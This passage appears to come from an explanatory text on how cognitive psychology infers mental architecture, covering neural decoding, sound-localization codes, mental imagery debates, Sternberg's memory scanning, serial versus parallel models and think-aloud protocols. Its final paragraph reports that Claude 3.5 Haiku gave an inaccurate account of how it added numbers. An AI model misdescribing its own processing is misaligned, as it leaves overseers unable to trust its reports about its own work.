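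This correlation is some evidence that the brain uses the later pattern, but a lapse of attention could weaken the pattern and separately cause an error. *MINT*, a set of software tools, calculates how much of the information neurons carry about a stimulus is also information about the animal's choice. But a neuron that plays no part in the choice could still score well if its activity resembled that of neurons that do.

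Ritchie and colleagues prefer to test whether the structure of the decoded activity predicts behaviour. The further an activity pattern lies from a classifier's boundary between two categories, the faster people tend to categorise the object. This relationship shows more than successful decoding does, because the classifier didn't learn from response times. But activity in an area that only received a copy of the pattern might predict response times equally well.

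Another approach is to look for the brain area that uses the signal. De-Wit and colleagues point out that the motor cortex, which produces the response in most experiments, is unlikely to use V1's signals directly. The neighbouring area V2 is a more plausible candidate, so an investigator could test which features of V1's activity cause a response in V2.

The form in which neurons represent information is easier to identify when the signal is close to the behaviour it controls. *Cerebellar Purkinje cells control eye movements with a rapid rate code* examined neurons closely linked to eye movements. Their firing rate affected the movements, but the irregularity of their spikes seemed to make no difference. Models suggested that spike timing might matter at other synapses, so the finding may not apply elsewhere in the brain.

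The most direct evidence comes from intervention. In monkeys, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) reflect the build-up of evidence for looking at one target rather than another. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two monkeys judged which way dots were moving, and the other two judged which of two lights had flashed first. All four answered by looking towards a target on the left or right.

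Over the first hundred trials, the monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In the sessions with a clear effect, their accuracy was initially about 60 per cent when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when the other target was correct. In most sessions this bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials, even though the neurons were still silent.

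Two earlier studies had found little or no effect from silencing LIP. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, and suggest that the smaller inactivations had weaker effects and allowed faster compensation. The songbirds recovered as HVC's own activity returned to normal, but recovery after LIP was silenced seems to have depended on other neurons taking over. Silencing neurons may therefore have no effect even if the brain was using them.

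Silencing also removes all the information an area carries, so it can't show which information mattered. Stimulation can be more specific. In an earlier experiment, stimulating LIP neurons that represented one of the two targets made monkeys slightly more likely to choose that target. Their response times also changed about as much as expected if the stimulation had acted like extra evidence. Activation patching in artificial networks follows the same logic, but gives the experimenter far more control over the network's state.

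### Two formats for the direction of a sound

Even when we know that a brain uses some information, we may not know how the brain represents it. Barn owls and mammals both locate a sound partly by the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. The largest possible difference depends on head size. *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons* gives it as about 750 microseconds (millionths of a second) in humans and 130 in gerbils.

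Lloyd Jeffress's 1948 scheme would represent these differences as a map. Suppose a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left. A neuron whose path from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the left will receive both signals at once and fire most. If the paths to neighbouring neurons differ in length, the position of the most active neuron indicates the direction of the sound.

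The owl's brainstem has paths like these. However, Palanca-Castan and Köppl (2015) point out in *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis* that the supporting data came from parts of the brainstem that respond to sounds above 3,000 hertz in owls and above 1,000 hertz in chickens. The evidence about how birds locate low-pitched sounds is therefore weaker.

Mammals seem to do something different. In 2001, physiologists reported recordings from 520 neurons on one side of the guinea pig's midbrain, 432 of which responded most when the sound reached the opposite ear first. Their preferred delays were mostly between 150 and 300 microseconds, but the physiologists estimated that a guinea pig's head can produce delays of only about 150 microseconds. If these neurons formed a map, many of them would represent directions from which no sound could come.

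But the neurons' firing rates changed most steeply for sounds from almost straight ahead, where mammals are best at telling directions apart. This suggests a format in which the brain adds up the activity on each side and compares the totals. Suppose the total is 60 on the left and 40 on the right. Since each side responds more to sounds from the opposite direction, the sound is slightly to the right. If the totals are 70 and 30, it is further to the right.

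Results from small animals may not apply to larger ones. *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* notes that neurons on each side of a mammal's brain prefer delays between the ears that centre on about an eighth of a sound wave's cycle. At 500 hertz, this is about 250 microseconds, which is longer than any delay a gerbil's head could produce but well within the range of a human head. As a sound moved towards one side of a person, a neuron with this preference would fire more at first and then less, so comparing the total firing on the two sides of the brain would work less well.

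Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013), in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, compared the formats using simulated neurons based on recordings from guinea pigs and cats. One decoder used only the difference in total activity between the two sides. Another compared the whole pattern of activity with the average pattern for each possible delay. For noise containing many frequencies, the pattern decoder's error was about half as large in the guinea pig model, and its advantage was even greater in the cat model. At 1,300 hertz, the difference in total activity was also the same for delays of 100 and 300 microseconds, so it could not distinguish them.

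Goodman and colleagues also assumed that a guinea pig can experience delays of up to 300 microseconds, which would make many of the puzzling preferred delays possible after all. They conclude that the totals don't contain enough information to explain how reliably animals locate sounds. They also note that the pattern decoder can work with neurons from only one side, which fits studies of damage to one side of the brain. The simulation shows that the individual neurons carry extra information about direction, but not that the brain uses it. *Location Coding by Opponent Neural Populations in the Auditory Cortex* (Stecker, Harrington and Middlebrooks, 2005) found that most neurons in the cat's auditory cortex preferred sounds far to the left or right, as would be expected if the brain compares the two sides.

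People's mistakes are evidence of which information they use. In *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*, Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019) found that people hear quiet sounds as closer to straight ahead than loud ones. If the brain used a map, with each neuron responding most to one direction, the same neuron should be the most active whatever the volume. But if the brain uses the difference in total activity between its two hemispheres, a quieter sound that halves both totals also halves the difference, for example from 60 − 40 = 20 to 30 − 20 = 10, and so seems closer to straight ahead.

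This favours a comparison of totals in humans, but that conclusion also depends on how the brain makes the comparison. If it divided the difference by the total activity, the loud sound would give 20/100 and the quiet one 10/50, both equal to 0.2, and the shift would disappear. The experiment therefore tests a format together with a process for reading it.

The format may also change from one stage of hearing to the next. *A mammalian inferior colliculus model for sound source separation* simulates midbrain neurons that get a wide range of preferred delays from different mixtures of inputs, without paths of systematically different lengths. The simulation reconstructed sound sources almost as well as the theoretical best for a system with such paths. So even if mammals lack the owl's wiring, they may still have neurons that prefer many different directions.

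### Mental rotation

People who imagine an object turning often feel that they are watching it turn. The term "mental image" can mean either this experience or a picture-like representation that might underlie it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* notes. Psychologists have argued about the representation.

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether the two objects had the same shape or were mirror images. When the shapes were the same, the time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0 degrees to about four seconds at 180 degrees. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the plane of the page.

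The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn thought people use representations that work like pictures. In a computer model that he and Steven Shwartz described in 1977, an image is a set of points in a two-dimensional space. On this account, larger rotations take longer because the image has to pass through the angles in between. Kosslyn also found that people took longer to move their attention between two places in an imagined scene when the places were further apart.

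Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the representation is more like a description, made up of propositions such as "the lamp is above the table". People can recall their living room without searching through a stack of mental pictures, and when they forget part of a scene they tend to lose a meaningful part, such as the lamp, rather than a corner of the picture.

Pylyshyn also thought people might reproduce the time a real movement would take because they know how real objects move. If so, changing their beliefs about the movement should change their response times. This explanation is plausible when an experimenter asks people to imagine moving across a scene, but it seems less natural for Shepard and Metzler's task, in which people only had to say whether two shapes matched.

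### Anderson's mimicry argument

John Anderson, who later developed rational analysis, thought neither side could win with evidence of this kind. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he began by showing that a picture theory could survive Pylyshyn's objections. In his deliberately crude model, the mind stores several small pictures of the meaningful parts of a scene and links them to words. A word can then retrieve a picture directly, and losing a picture means losing a meaningful part of the scene.

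He then argued that behaviour never tests a representation by itself, only a representation together with the processes that use it. Suppose one theory has a process *E* that encodes a stimulus as a representation *I*, a process *T* that transforms it, and a process *D* that turns the result into a response. A rival theory uses another format. Let *f* translate each representation in the original theory into a different one in the rival, and let *f*⁻¹ translate it back. The rival encodes the same stimulus as *f*(*I*), and its other processes are

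*T*′(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*x*))) and *D*′(*x*) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*x*))

Applying *T*′ to *f*(*I*) gives *f*(*T*(*I*)), the translation of what the original theory has at the same stage. *D*′ translates this back and produces the same response. If each step also takes the same time in both theories, they predict the same response times. (Psychologists had found a similar problem in telling serial from parallel processing.)

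In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid a little at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. In the rival theory, the mind stores a list of the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, along with the angle of the whole letter. It then changes this last angle a little at a time.

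If each step covers 2 degrees and takes a thirtieth of a second, both theories predict 60 steps and a delay of 2 seconds for a letter tilted by 120 degrees.

One objection is that a list could replace 120 with 0 at once, so it has no need to change the angle gradually. Anderson replied that the picture theory also needs an extra assumption to explain gradual change, since a computer can rotate a stored picture in a single operation. This seems right for pictures in a computer. But if an image consisted of activity in brain tissue, and each point could pass its contents only to its neighbours, the medium itself would make movement gradual. The picture theory would then have an advantage, though it would depend on a claim about the brain.

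The formula for *T*′ also gives a reason to doubt the rival. A system that followed it literally would still use pictures, because at every step it would turn the description back into a picture, rotate the picture and describe it again. It would also have to do these three operations in the time the original theory allows for one. Anderson accepted that the formula shows only that some rival exists, but he thought that in practice there is usually a simpler one, like the list with a changing angle.

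In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He accused Anderson of several fallacies, including the assumption that the states of rival theories always correspond through a reversible function. No such function exists if one format loses information that the other keeps. For example, a list that left out which way the parts of a letter faced couldn't distinguish an R from its mirror image. Anderson's theorem doesn't cover these cases, so behaviour can still show which distinctions a representation preserves.

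Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit just because someone can adjust it to fit results collected in support of images. Anderson replied that picture theories had predicted those results only with the help of assumptions about processes. His point about the original predictions is fair, but a theory whose assumptions are fixed before an experiment can be contradicted by the results, while a rival constructed afterwards to fit them avoids that risk.

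Anderson also considered choosing between formats by simplicity and by efficiency, which led to opposite conclusions. A single format for words and scenes would be simpler, since the same psychological laws could cover both. Several formats could be more efficient. The designers of the programming language INTERLISP had added arrays and strings to a language that originally had only lists, because storing everything in lists made some tasks very slow. Anderson found the similar case for separate visual, verbal and abstract formats in the mind "quite compelling".

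He didn't conclude that psychologists should stop building theories. No theory of the time came close to explaining all the results on imagery, and an experiment that refuted one would also refute every other theory that made the same predictions.

Anderson acknowledged that evidence from the brain could settle the matter, for instance if someone found a grid of activity on its surface that matched the imagined object. V1 does contain a map of the visual field, and Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which classifiers could decode a stimulus from V1 while people were only remembering it. By itself, this result shows only that V1 carried the information. But in 1999, Kosslyn and colleagues disrupted activity in this part of the brain with magnetic pulses, and people became worse at comparing patterns of stripes they were imagining.

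This is good evidence that some visual imagery depends on areas laid out like a picture, though the pulses can't show that other areas use the layout as a picture. It also doesn't show that mental rotation happens in V1. V1's map is flat, yet people rotate objects in depth as quickly as in the plane of the page.

Recordings from monkeys provide more direct evidence that some rotations are gradual. In a 1989 experiment by Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues, a monkey saw a light and had to move its arm at a right angle to the light's direction. Each neuron in its motor cortex fired most for movements in a particular direction. The average of these directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron was firing, pointed towards the light at first and then turned gradually towards the direction of the movement. A single direction is an angle, though, so this result fits Anderson's list as well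 as a rotating picture.

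## Order, timing and control among subsystems

We could know every subsystem that a reader uses to say "yacht", and the format of every representation, and still not know how the subsystems work together. She might search for a stored pronunciation first, and assemble one from the letters only if the search fails. She might start both processes at once and say whichever pronunciation is ready first. Or a controller might decide which process to use and interrupt the other. The reader would behave differently in each case, even with the same parts. For example, if she always searched first, anything that slowed the search would also delay her reading of a made-up word like "blick".

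Processing is serial if each process finishes before the next begins, and parallel if several run at the same time. Psychologists have tried to tell the two apart mainly by measuring how long people take to respond.

### Scanning a list in memory

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Saul Sternberg (1966) studied how people search a short list they have just memorised. Eight students saw between one and six digits, one at a time. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, they saw a test digit and pulled one lever if it was in the list and another if it wasn't. They pulled the wrong lever on 1.3 per cent of trials.

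The average response time rose in a straight line, by about 38 milliseconds for each digit in the list, from roughly 435 milliseconds for one digit to 625 for six. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another, at 25 to 30 digits per second. Extending the line to zero digits gives 397 milliseconds, which he took to be the time needed for everything else, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever.

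If people stopped as soon as they found a match, they would need an average of 3.5 comparisons when the test digit was in a list of six, but all six when it wasn't. Each extra digit would add only half as much time to "yes" responses as to "no" responses. For lists of two or more digits, however, each extra digit added about the same amount of time to both. Sternberg inferred that the search is exhaustive, meaning it continues to the end of the list even after a match.

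Searching a whole list of digits before checking for a match could be faster than stopping at the match, even though it seems wasteful. Suppose each comparison takes 38 milliseconds, and the search must pause for 100 milliseconds to check whether there has been a match. Finding a match in a list of six would take 483 milliseconds on average with a check after every digit, but 328 with a single check at the end.

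Sternberg also considered whether people might make all the comparisons at once. Longer lists would still take more time, because people couldn't respond until the slowest comparison finished, but each extra digit would add less time than the one before. For example, if comparison times were independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 100 milliseconds, the average times for one, two and three digits would be 100, 150 and 183 milliseconds. Sternberg calculated the fastest increase that independent parallel comparisons could produce, and the response times he measured rose faster.

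### Additive effects and stages

In the nineteenth century, Franciscus Donders estimated how long a mental step takes by comparing a task that includes the step with one that doesn't. Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) introduced a more general way to divide up a task, the additive-factors method, which only requires the experimenter to make a step slower or faster.

In the memory task, for example, we could smudge the test digit. If smudging slows only the recognition of the digit, it might add 60 milliseconds whether the list has one digit or six. The effects of smudging and list length then add together, which suggests that smudging and list length influence different stages. If smudging instead slows every comparison by 10 milliseconds, it will add 10 milliseconds for one digit and 60 for six. The effects then interact, because smudging and list length influence the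 same stage. *Additive Effects of Item-Specific and Congruency Sequence Effects in the Vocal Stroop* reports that Sternberg found the effects were additive.

Researchers can divide a task further by using several manipulations. *Timing the Brain* describes a task in which people judge whether a number is above or below five. Stanislas Dehaene divided it into four stages: identifying the number, comparing it with five, choosing a response and checking for errors. Writing "three" instead of "3" affected the first stage, and using a number closer to five affected the second. Changing the responding hand affected the third, and the fourth differed between correct responses and errors. All the effects were additive.

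The inference from additive effects to separate stages depends on three premises:

1. The task consists of stages, each of which finishes before the next begins.
2. Each manipulation changes the duration of one stage without affecting the others.
3. The experiment is sensitive enough to detect an interaction if there is one.

If the first two premises are true, the effects must be additive, because the total time is the sum of the stages' durations. But additive effects don't prove the premises. *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) says that additivity supports both premises together, just as a successful prediction supports any theory.

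One alternative is that people use different pathways on different trials. Suppose a person uses pathway A on half the trials and pathway B on the rest. One manipulation slows A by 40 milliseconds and another slows B by 60. The first raises the average response time by 20 milliseconds, the second by 30 and both together by 50. The effects are additive, although the person never uses A and B on the same trial. To rule out such cases, Sternberg and Seth Roberts looked at how much response times varied as well as their averages.

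Another alternative is a cascade, in which a process passes on partial results as soon as it has any. *Reading Aloud* compares this to water running down a flight of stairs. When someone reads "yacht", the first letters she identifies could begin to activate the word's pronunciation before she has identified the last. Some cascades also produce additive or nearly additive effects on average times.

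Sternberg argues that all the rival models shown to produce additive effects did so through distinct processes that the experimenter could influence separately. If he is right, additive effects are better evidence that a task involves more than one process than that those processes run in sequence.

Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, challenged the inference from additive effects to discrete stages. In the Stroop task, people respond more slowly when the colour is pale and when the word doesn't match it, and the two delays add together. Stafford and Gurney argued that a model with a single process affected by both factors could explain this. Sternberg replied that the effects weren't additive in their own simulation. The extra delay from a mismatched word should have been constant, but at five increasing strengths of colour it was 1.77,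 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in the model's units of time.

A stage is a period of processing, and the same subsystem may work in more than one stage, so even a correct division into stages isn't a list of subsystems. In Sternberg's example, a reader identifies a letter, then revises that identification based on the letters around it. The revision could be a later stage that reuses the letter-recognising subsystem.

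### How serial and parallel processes can produce the same times

Sternberg's straight line excluded only parallel comparisons that don't slow each other down. Townsend (1990) points out in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that a parallel system with limited capacity can produce the same line. Suppose all the comparisons share a fixed capacity, enough to complete one every 38 milliseconds on average. With six digits, each comparison starts at a sixth of full speed. When one finishes, the others divide its share. The whole list takes an average of 38 milliseconds per digit, as it would if the system made one comparison at a time.

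Serial and parallel systems can match far more closely than this. Suppose processes A and B start together and both must finish. Their finishing times are exponentially distributed, so an unfinished process is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has been running. A finishes at a rate of 3 per second and B at a rate of 1 per second, so on average A takes a third of a second and B takes one second.

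While both are running, the rate at which either finishes is 3 + 1 = 4 per second, so the first finish comes after 0.25 seconds on average. A is first three quarters of the time. Whichever process is left then needs its usual average time, because under an exponential distribution the time already spent doesn't shorten the wait:

| First to finish | Share of trials | Average time to first finish | Average further time |
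|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0.25 s | 1 s for B |
| B | 25% | 0.25 s | 0.333 s for A |

The average time to finish both is

0.25 + (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.333) = 1.083 seconds

We can now build a serial system that matches it. On 75 per cent of trials, chosen at random, this system does A alone at a rate of 4 per second, then B at 1 per second. On the other 25 per cent, it does B alone at 4 per second, then A at 3 per second. The two systems have the same averages and the same probability of every possible order and pair of finishing times. We therefore couldn't tell which system had produced a set of data, even with the exact finishing times of A and B on a million trials.

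The serial system is rather odd because it does B four times as fast when B comes first. One could reject it for that reason, but Townsend warns that simplicity is hard to measure and often depends on the theorist's taste. Anderson's argument about the formats of mental images led to a similar difficulty.

A parallel model can't always match a serial one. If a serial system always finishes A before starting B, a parallel system can match it only if B makes no progress until A is done, and then it isn't really parallel. Townsend notes that serial models of response times are often the more general class, so evidence that fits a parallel model may not count against serial ones. This applies to the mathematical descriptions, and two machines with the same finishing times can still work differently inside. Before either A or B is finished, only the parallel machine is working on both at once.

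Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They say that researchers have often confused the question of whether a system is serial or parallel with whether it can stop early, whether its processes affect each other, and how its speed changes with the amount of work.

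Some experiments can still distinguish large classes of models. In one that Townsend describes, people look for a target in a display where every item is a target, so they can respond as soon as they have processed one. In a serial search, the number of targets shouldn't affect response time. In most parallel searches, more targets should mean faster responses, because the fastest of several processes is likely to finish sooner than a single process would. Townsend thinks the results mostly favour parallel processing. Finding no speedup would be less informative, since a parallel system with a fixed total capacity would also take the same time to complete its first item regardless of the number of targets.

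Another experiment compares showing five items together for 200 milliseconds with showing them one at a time for 200 milliseconds each. A serial system would have only about 40 milliseconds per item when they appear together, so it should make more errors. The experiments Townsend cites again supported parallel processing. But both methods used visual displays, and people may search memorised lists differently.

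### Systems factorial technology

Systems factorial technology, which Townsend and others developed from Sternberg's additive-factors method, changes the speed of each process separately while keeping the number of processes the same. With two processes there are four conditions. By convention, L marks a process that the experimenter has made slow and H one that is fast, so LH means that the first is slow and the second fast. The mean interaction contrast (MIC) compares the average response times:

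MIC = (*RT*_LL − *RT*_LH) − (*RT*_HL − *RT*_HH)

It measures how much the effect of slowing one process depends on the speed of the other.

Suppose each process takes exactly 300 milliseconds when slow and 200 when fast. If the system is serial and must finish both, the times add up to 600, 500, 500 and 400, and the MIC is zero. If it is parallel and must finish both, it takes as long as the slower process. That is 200 milliseconds when both are fast and 300 otherwise, so the MIC is −100.

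A third possibility is coactive processing, in which two sources add their signals together until the total is high enough for a response. Suppose the system needs 1,200 units of signal, and each source supplies 1 unit per millisecond when slow and 2 when fast. The MIC is then +100. The MIC is also positive for a parallel system that responds as soon as either process finishes, so averages alone can't distinguish the two.

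The survivor interaction contrast (SIC) does this by using the whole distribution of response times. Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that the person hasn't yet responded at time *t*. Then

SIC(*t*) = [*S*_LL(*t*) − *S*_LH(*t*)] − [*S*_HL(*t*) − *S*_HH(*t*)]

In the serial example, no condition has finished before 400 milliseconds, so the SIC is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Between 400 and 500 milliseconds, only the condition with two fast processes has finished, so the SIC is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Between 500 and 600 milliseconds, only the condition with two slow processes is unfinished, so the SIC is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The total area under the curve always equals the MIC, which is zero here, so the negative and positive areas cancel out.

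| Arrangement | Both slow | One slow | Both fast | MIC | SIC over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, must finish both | 600 | 500 | 400 | 0 | Negative, then positive, with equal areas |
| Serial, one is enough | 300 | 250 on average | 200 | 0 | Zero throughout |
| Parallel, must finish both | 300 | 300 | 200 | −100 | Negative |
| Parallel, one is enough | 300 | 200 | 200 | +100 | Positive |
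| Coactive | 600 | 400 | 300 | +100 | A small negative part, then a larger positive one |

Real response times vary from trial to trial, which smooths these curves but leaves the patterns recognisable. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* uses these patterns to study how people combine the features of a face.

The method can also distinguish the two systems with identical finishing times. Suppose A and B each have a rate of 3 per second when fast and 1 per second when slow. If they run in parallel, the average time to finish both is 1.5 seconds when both are slow, 1.083 seconds when only one is slow, and 0.5 seconds when both are fast. The MIC is 1.5 − 1.083 − 1.083 + 0.5 = −0.167 seconds, whereas a serial system should give zero.

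The serial imitation could still match all these times, but only if slowing A also slowed B on trials where B came first. The method therefore depends on selective influence, the premise that each manipulation changes the speed of only one process. This is also the second premise of the additive-factors method.

Fific (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, reanalysed an experiment that applied the method to memory search. Five people memorised two made-up words and then saw a test word. The experimenters slowed each comparison by making the memorised word sound more like the test word. Fific used only trials on which the test word was absent, so people had to check both words. Two people's average times, in milliseconds, after a two-second delay were:

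| | Both slow | First slow | Second slow | Both fast | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 628 | 567 | 561 | 507 | +7 |
| Person 2 | 748 | 730 | 717 | 672 | −27 |

The first person's MIC was not reliably different from zero, which suggests a serial search. The second's was reliably negative, which suggests a parallel one. Fific analysed each of the five people at two delays, and classified six of the ten results as serial and four as parallel. Averaged over everyone, the MIC was −15, which would have suggested that they all searched in parallel. Averaging could even produce evidence for serial search when nobody searched serially, because a mixture of parallel and coactive searchers can have an average MIC of zero.

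The serial results are less secure than the parallel ones because they rest on not finding an interaction. One of the six had an MIC of −21, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The lists were also much shorter, with two words compared to Sternberg's six digits. The number of conditions doubles with each extra process, so a full test of six processes would need 64 conditions. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that serial exhaustive search remained the best explanation. Fific's results suggest that different people may search in different ways.

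### Doing two tasks at once

The order in which processes run may depend on a limit that applies to many tasks. Suppose people have to press a key to show whether a tone is high or low, and then say which of two letters has appeared. They usually take longer to name the letter if it appears soon after the tone than if it appears later. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

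A common explanation, which Harold Pashler did much to develop, is a central bottleneck. People can perceive the letter while still dealing with the tone, but they can choose only one response at a time. Suppose each task needs 100 milliseconds for perception, 200 for choosing and 100 for responding, and the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The person has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds but can't start choosing its name until 300, when she finishes choosing a key. She says the name at 600, 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared instead of the usual 400.

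More specifically, this explanation predicts that if the letter is faint and takes 60 milliseconds longer to perceive, the response will come no later. She will be ready to choose its name at 210 milliseconds instead of 150, but she still has to wait until 300. If choosing the name takes 60 milliseconds longer, the response will come 60 milliseconds later. When the letter comes long after the tone, either change should delay the response by the full 60 milliseconds. Pashler and others found roughly this pattern, which is good evidence that the delay comes after perception.

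It is weaker evidence that people can make only one choice at a time. Suppose the two choices instead share a fixed capacity equally. From 150 milliseconds, each runs at half speed until the choice of key finishes at 450. The choice of name then needs another 50 milliseconds at full speed, so she again says the name at 600. The faint letter would not change that time. Sharing does change the first task, since she presses the key at 550 milliseconds instead of 400.

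Measuring both responses can therefore separate the two explanations. But experimenters often tell people to give priority to the first task, and people who could share their capacity between the tasks might then give nearly all of it to the first. After a lot of practice, some people can do certain pairs of simple tasks together with almost no delay, so at least part of the bottleneck may come from how people schedule their work rather than from a fixed limit in the architecture.

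### Reactive, deliberative and self-monitoring layers

A bottleneck forces processes to wait, but a controller can also interrupt them. A person who smells smoke while reading a letter aloud will probably stop in the middle of a sentence. To explain such changes, Sloman proposes an architecture with three layers, which he thinks evolved at different times:

- **Reactive:** mechanisms that respond automatically when certain conditions occur. They can cause a movement or a change inside the system.
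- **Deliberative:** mechanisms that consider what would happen if the person did various things, and make plans.
- **Meta-management:** mechanisms that monitor and evaluate the person's own thinking, and partly redirect it.

All three layers run at the same time, and the higher ones don't always control the lower ones. An alarm system receives signals from the whole architecture and can redirect all of it. Because it has to act quickly, it recognises simple patterns instead of reasoning, so it sometimes makes mistakes. A filter protects planning and self-monitoring from interruptions. Its threshold varies, so a noise that distracts someone from an idle thought may not distract her from an urgent one.

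Sloman uses the layers to distinguish kinds of emotion. Being startled or frightened needs only the reactive layer, perhaps with an alarm. Apprehension and relief also need the deliberative layer, because they involve thinking about what might happen or might have happened. Grief and infatuation involve a partial loss of control over one's attention, so they need the meta-management layer. Someone who is grieving may decide to think about work and find that she can't. On this view, insects may have only the reactive layer, and rats may lack meta-management.

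A double dissociation between making plans and flinching at a sudden noise would support the scheme's separation of deliberative and reactive mechanisms. If people often jumped back from a garden hose before realising it wasn't a snake, this would suggest a fast alarm that doesn't wait for careful recognition. If the layers run at the same time, hard planning shouldn't delay a simple reaction such as a blink until the plan is complete, so a delay of that kind would count against the scheme.

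These predictions aren't unique to Sloman's architecture. A single system that gave priority to urgent work would also ignore a faint noise when it was busy. The architecture can also fit many results that might seem to contradict it. If a rat appears relieved when an expected shock doesn't come, one could say that the rat has a deliberative layer after all, or that it has only learned a reaction that looks like relief.

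Sloman's account of emotions has a related problem. He defines the third class of emotions partly by their need for a meta-management layer, so an animal without that layer can't have them by definition, and we couldn't refute the claim that they need it by finding a counterexample. The definitions may still be useful, because they replace the vague question of whether an animal has emotions with the question of which mechanisms it has. But answering that question requires evidence about the mechanisms themselves.

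Sloman accepts that neither behaviour nor the physical brain will always reveal the architecture, and that there are "no guaranteed tests for correctness". He replies that this is true of any deep scientific problem. This is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but not to the objection that the scheme rules out too little. Making it easier to refute would require specifying what sets the filter's threshold, how fast the alarm works, and what each layer can do without the others. Researchers who write a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R as a working program have to settle many such details before it will run.

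## Computational models as evidence about an architecture

Psychologists can describe a reader as "retrieving the pronunciation" of a word without deciding what happens when two words fit the letters equally well. If they write the theory as a program, they have to decide, because the program won't run otherwise. If the program reads both "yacht" and "blick" correctly, they have shown that its design is sufficient for reading those words.

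Sloman (2004) points out in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that one example is enough to show that something is possible. A single working model can therefore prove that a design is sufficient for a capability, but not that people use the same design. Sloman adds that a trained system that only reacts can sometimes behave like one that plans, although it has to store far more special cases.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense. Many linguists thought this task required grammatical rules. Nobody had programmed any into the network, yet its performance changed during training much as children's does. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* objects that Rumelhart and McClelland said the network worked without rules but didn't analyse how it worked. The network proved that a system can learn the task without being given rules. It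 left open whether children learn this way and whether the network had developed something like rules of its own.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, describes a 1972 test of weak equivalence. Psychiatrists used a teletype to interview paranoid patients and PARRY, a program that simulated paranoia by keeping track of its levels of fear, anger and mistrust. Forty psychiatrists who read the transcripts did no better than chance at telling the patients from the program. This result gives little reason to think that paranoia works the way PARRY did.

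Strong equivalence also requires the same procedure. Cummins's two multiplying machines are weakly equivalent but not strongly equivalent, because one adds repeatedly and the other uses the column method taught at school. The difference affects more than their speed:

| | Repeated addition | Column method |
|---|---|---|
| Work for 27 × 32 | 32 additions | 4 single-digit products, then adding up |
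| Work for 27 × 64 | 64 additions | 4 single-digit products, then adding up |
| Work for two three-digit numbers | Up to 999 additions | 9 single-digit products, then adding up |
| A typical error in 27 × 32 = 864 | 837 or 891, from miscounting by one | 854, from forgetting to carry a 1 |
| Totals on the way to 864 | 27, 54, 81, 108 and so on | 54 and 810 |

Cognitive scientists use relative difficulty and errors as evidence for strong equivalence. The same problems should be hard for the model and the person. Someone who takes about as long to multiply 27 by 64 as by 32 is probably not adding repeatedly, since that would take twice as many additions. An answer that is wrong by exactly 27 suggests a miscount, and one that is wrong by 10 suggests a lost carry.

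Intermediate states, the partial results that a system goes through, are the most direct evidence but the hardest to get. They can also be ambiguous. A repeated adder passes through both 54 and 810 on the way to 864, so we couldn't identify someone's method from finding those numbers in her working, though we could from finding 108.

### Thinking aloud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected intermediate states by asking people to think aloud. In one of their puzzles, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The rightmost column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0, with 1 to carry. The next column adds two Ls and the carried 1, so R must be odd.

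According to Dawson, one person took 20 minutes to solve the puzzle and spoke 2,186 words. Newell and Simon turned the transcript into a graph of 238 states of knowledge, such as "R is odd". Links marked the steps between states and the times the person gave up on an idea and went back. They wrote a program of only 14 rules that accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of the graph.

Any program that solved the puzzle would have proved that its methods were sufficient to solve it. This one also reproduced most of one person's route to the solution, which is much less likely to happen by accident. However, Newell and Simon derived the rules from that person's transcript, so predicting how the same person solved a new puzzle would have been a stronger test.

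The think-aloud method assumes that people can report what is in their working memory without disturbing it. This assumes less than asking them to explain how they think. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added numbers by the method taught in school when it had not, and people may make similar mistakes about themselves. Thinking aloud also works only for slow, deliberate steps, and people can't report the steps by which they recognise the letter D.

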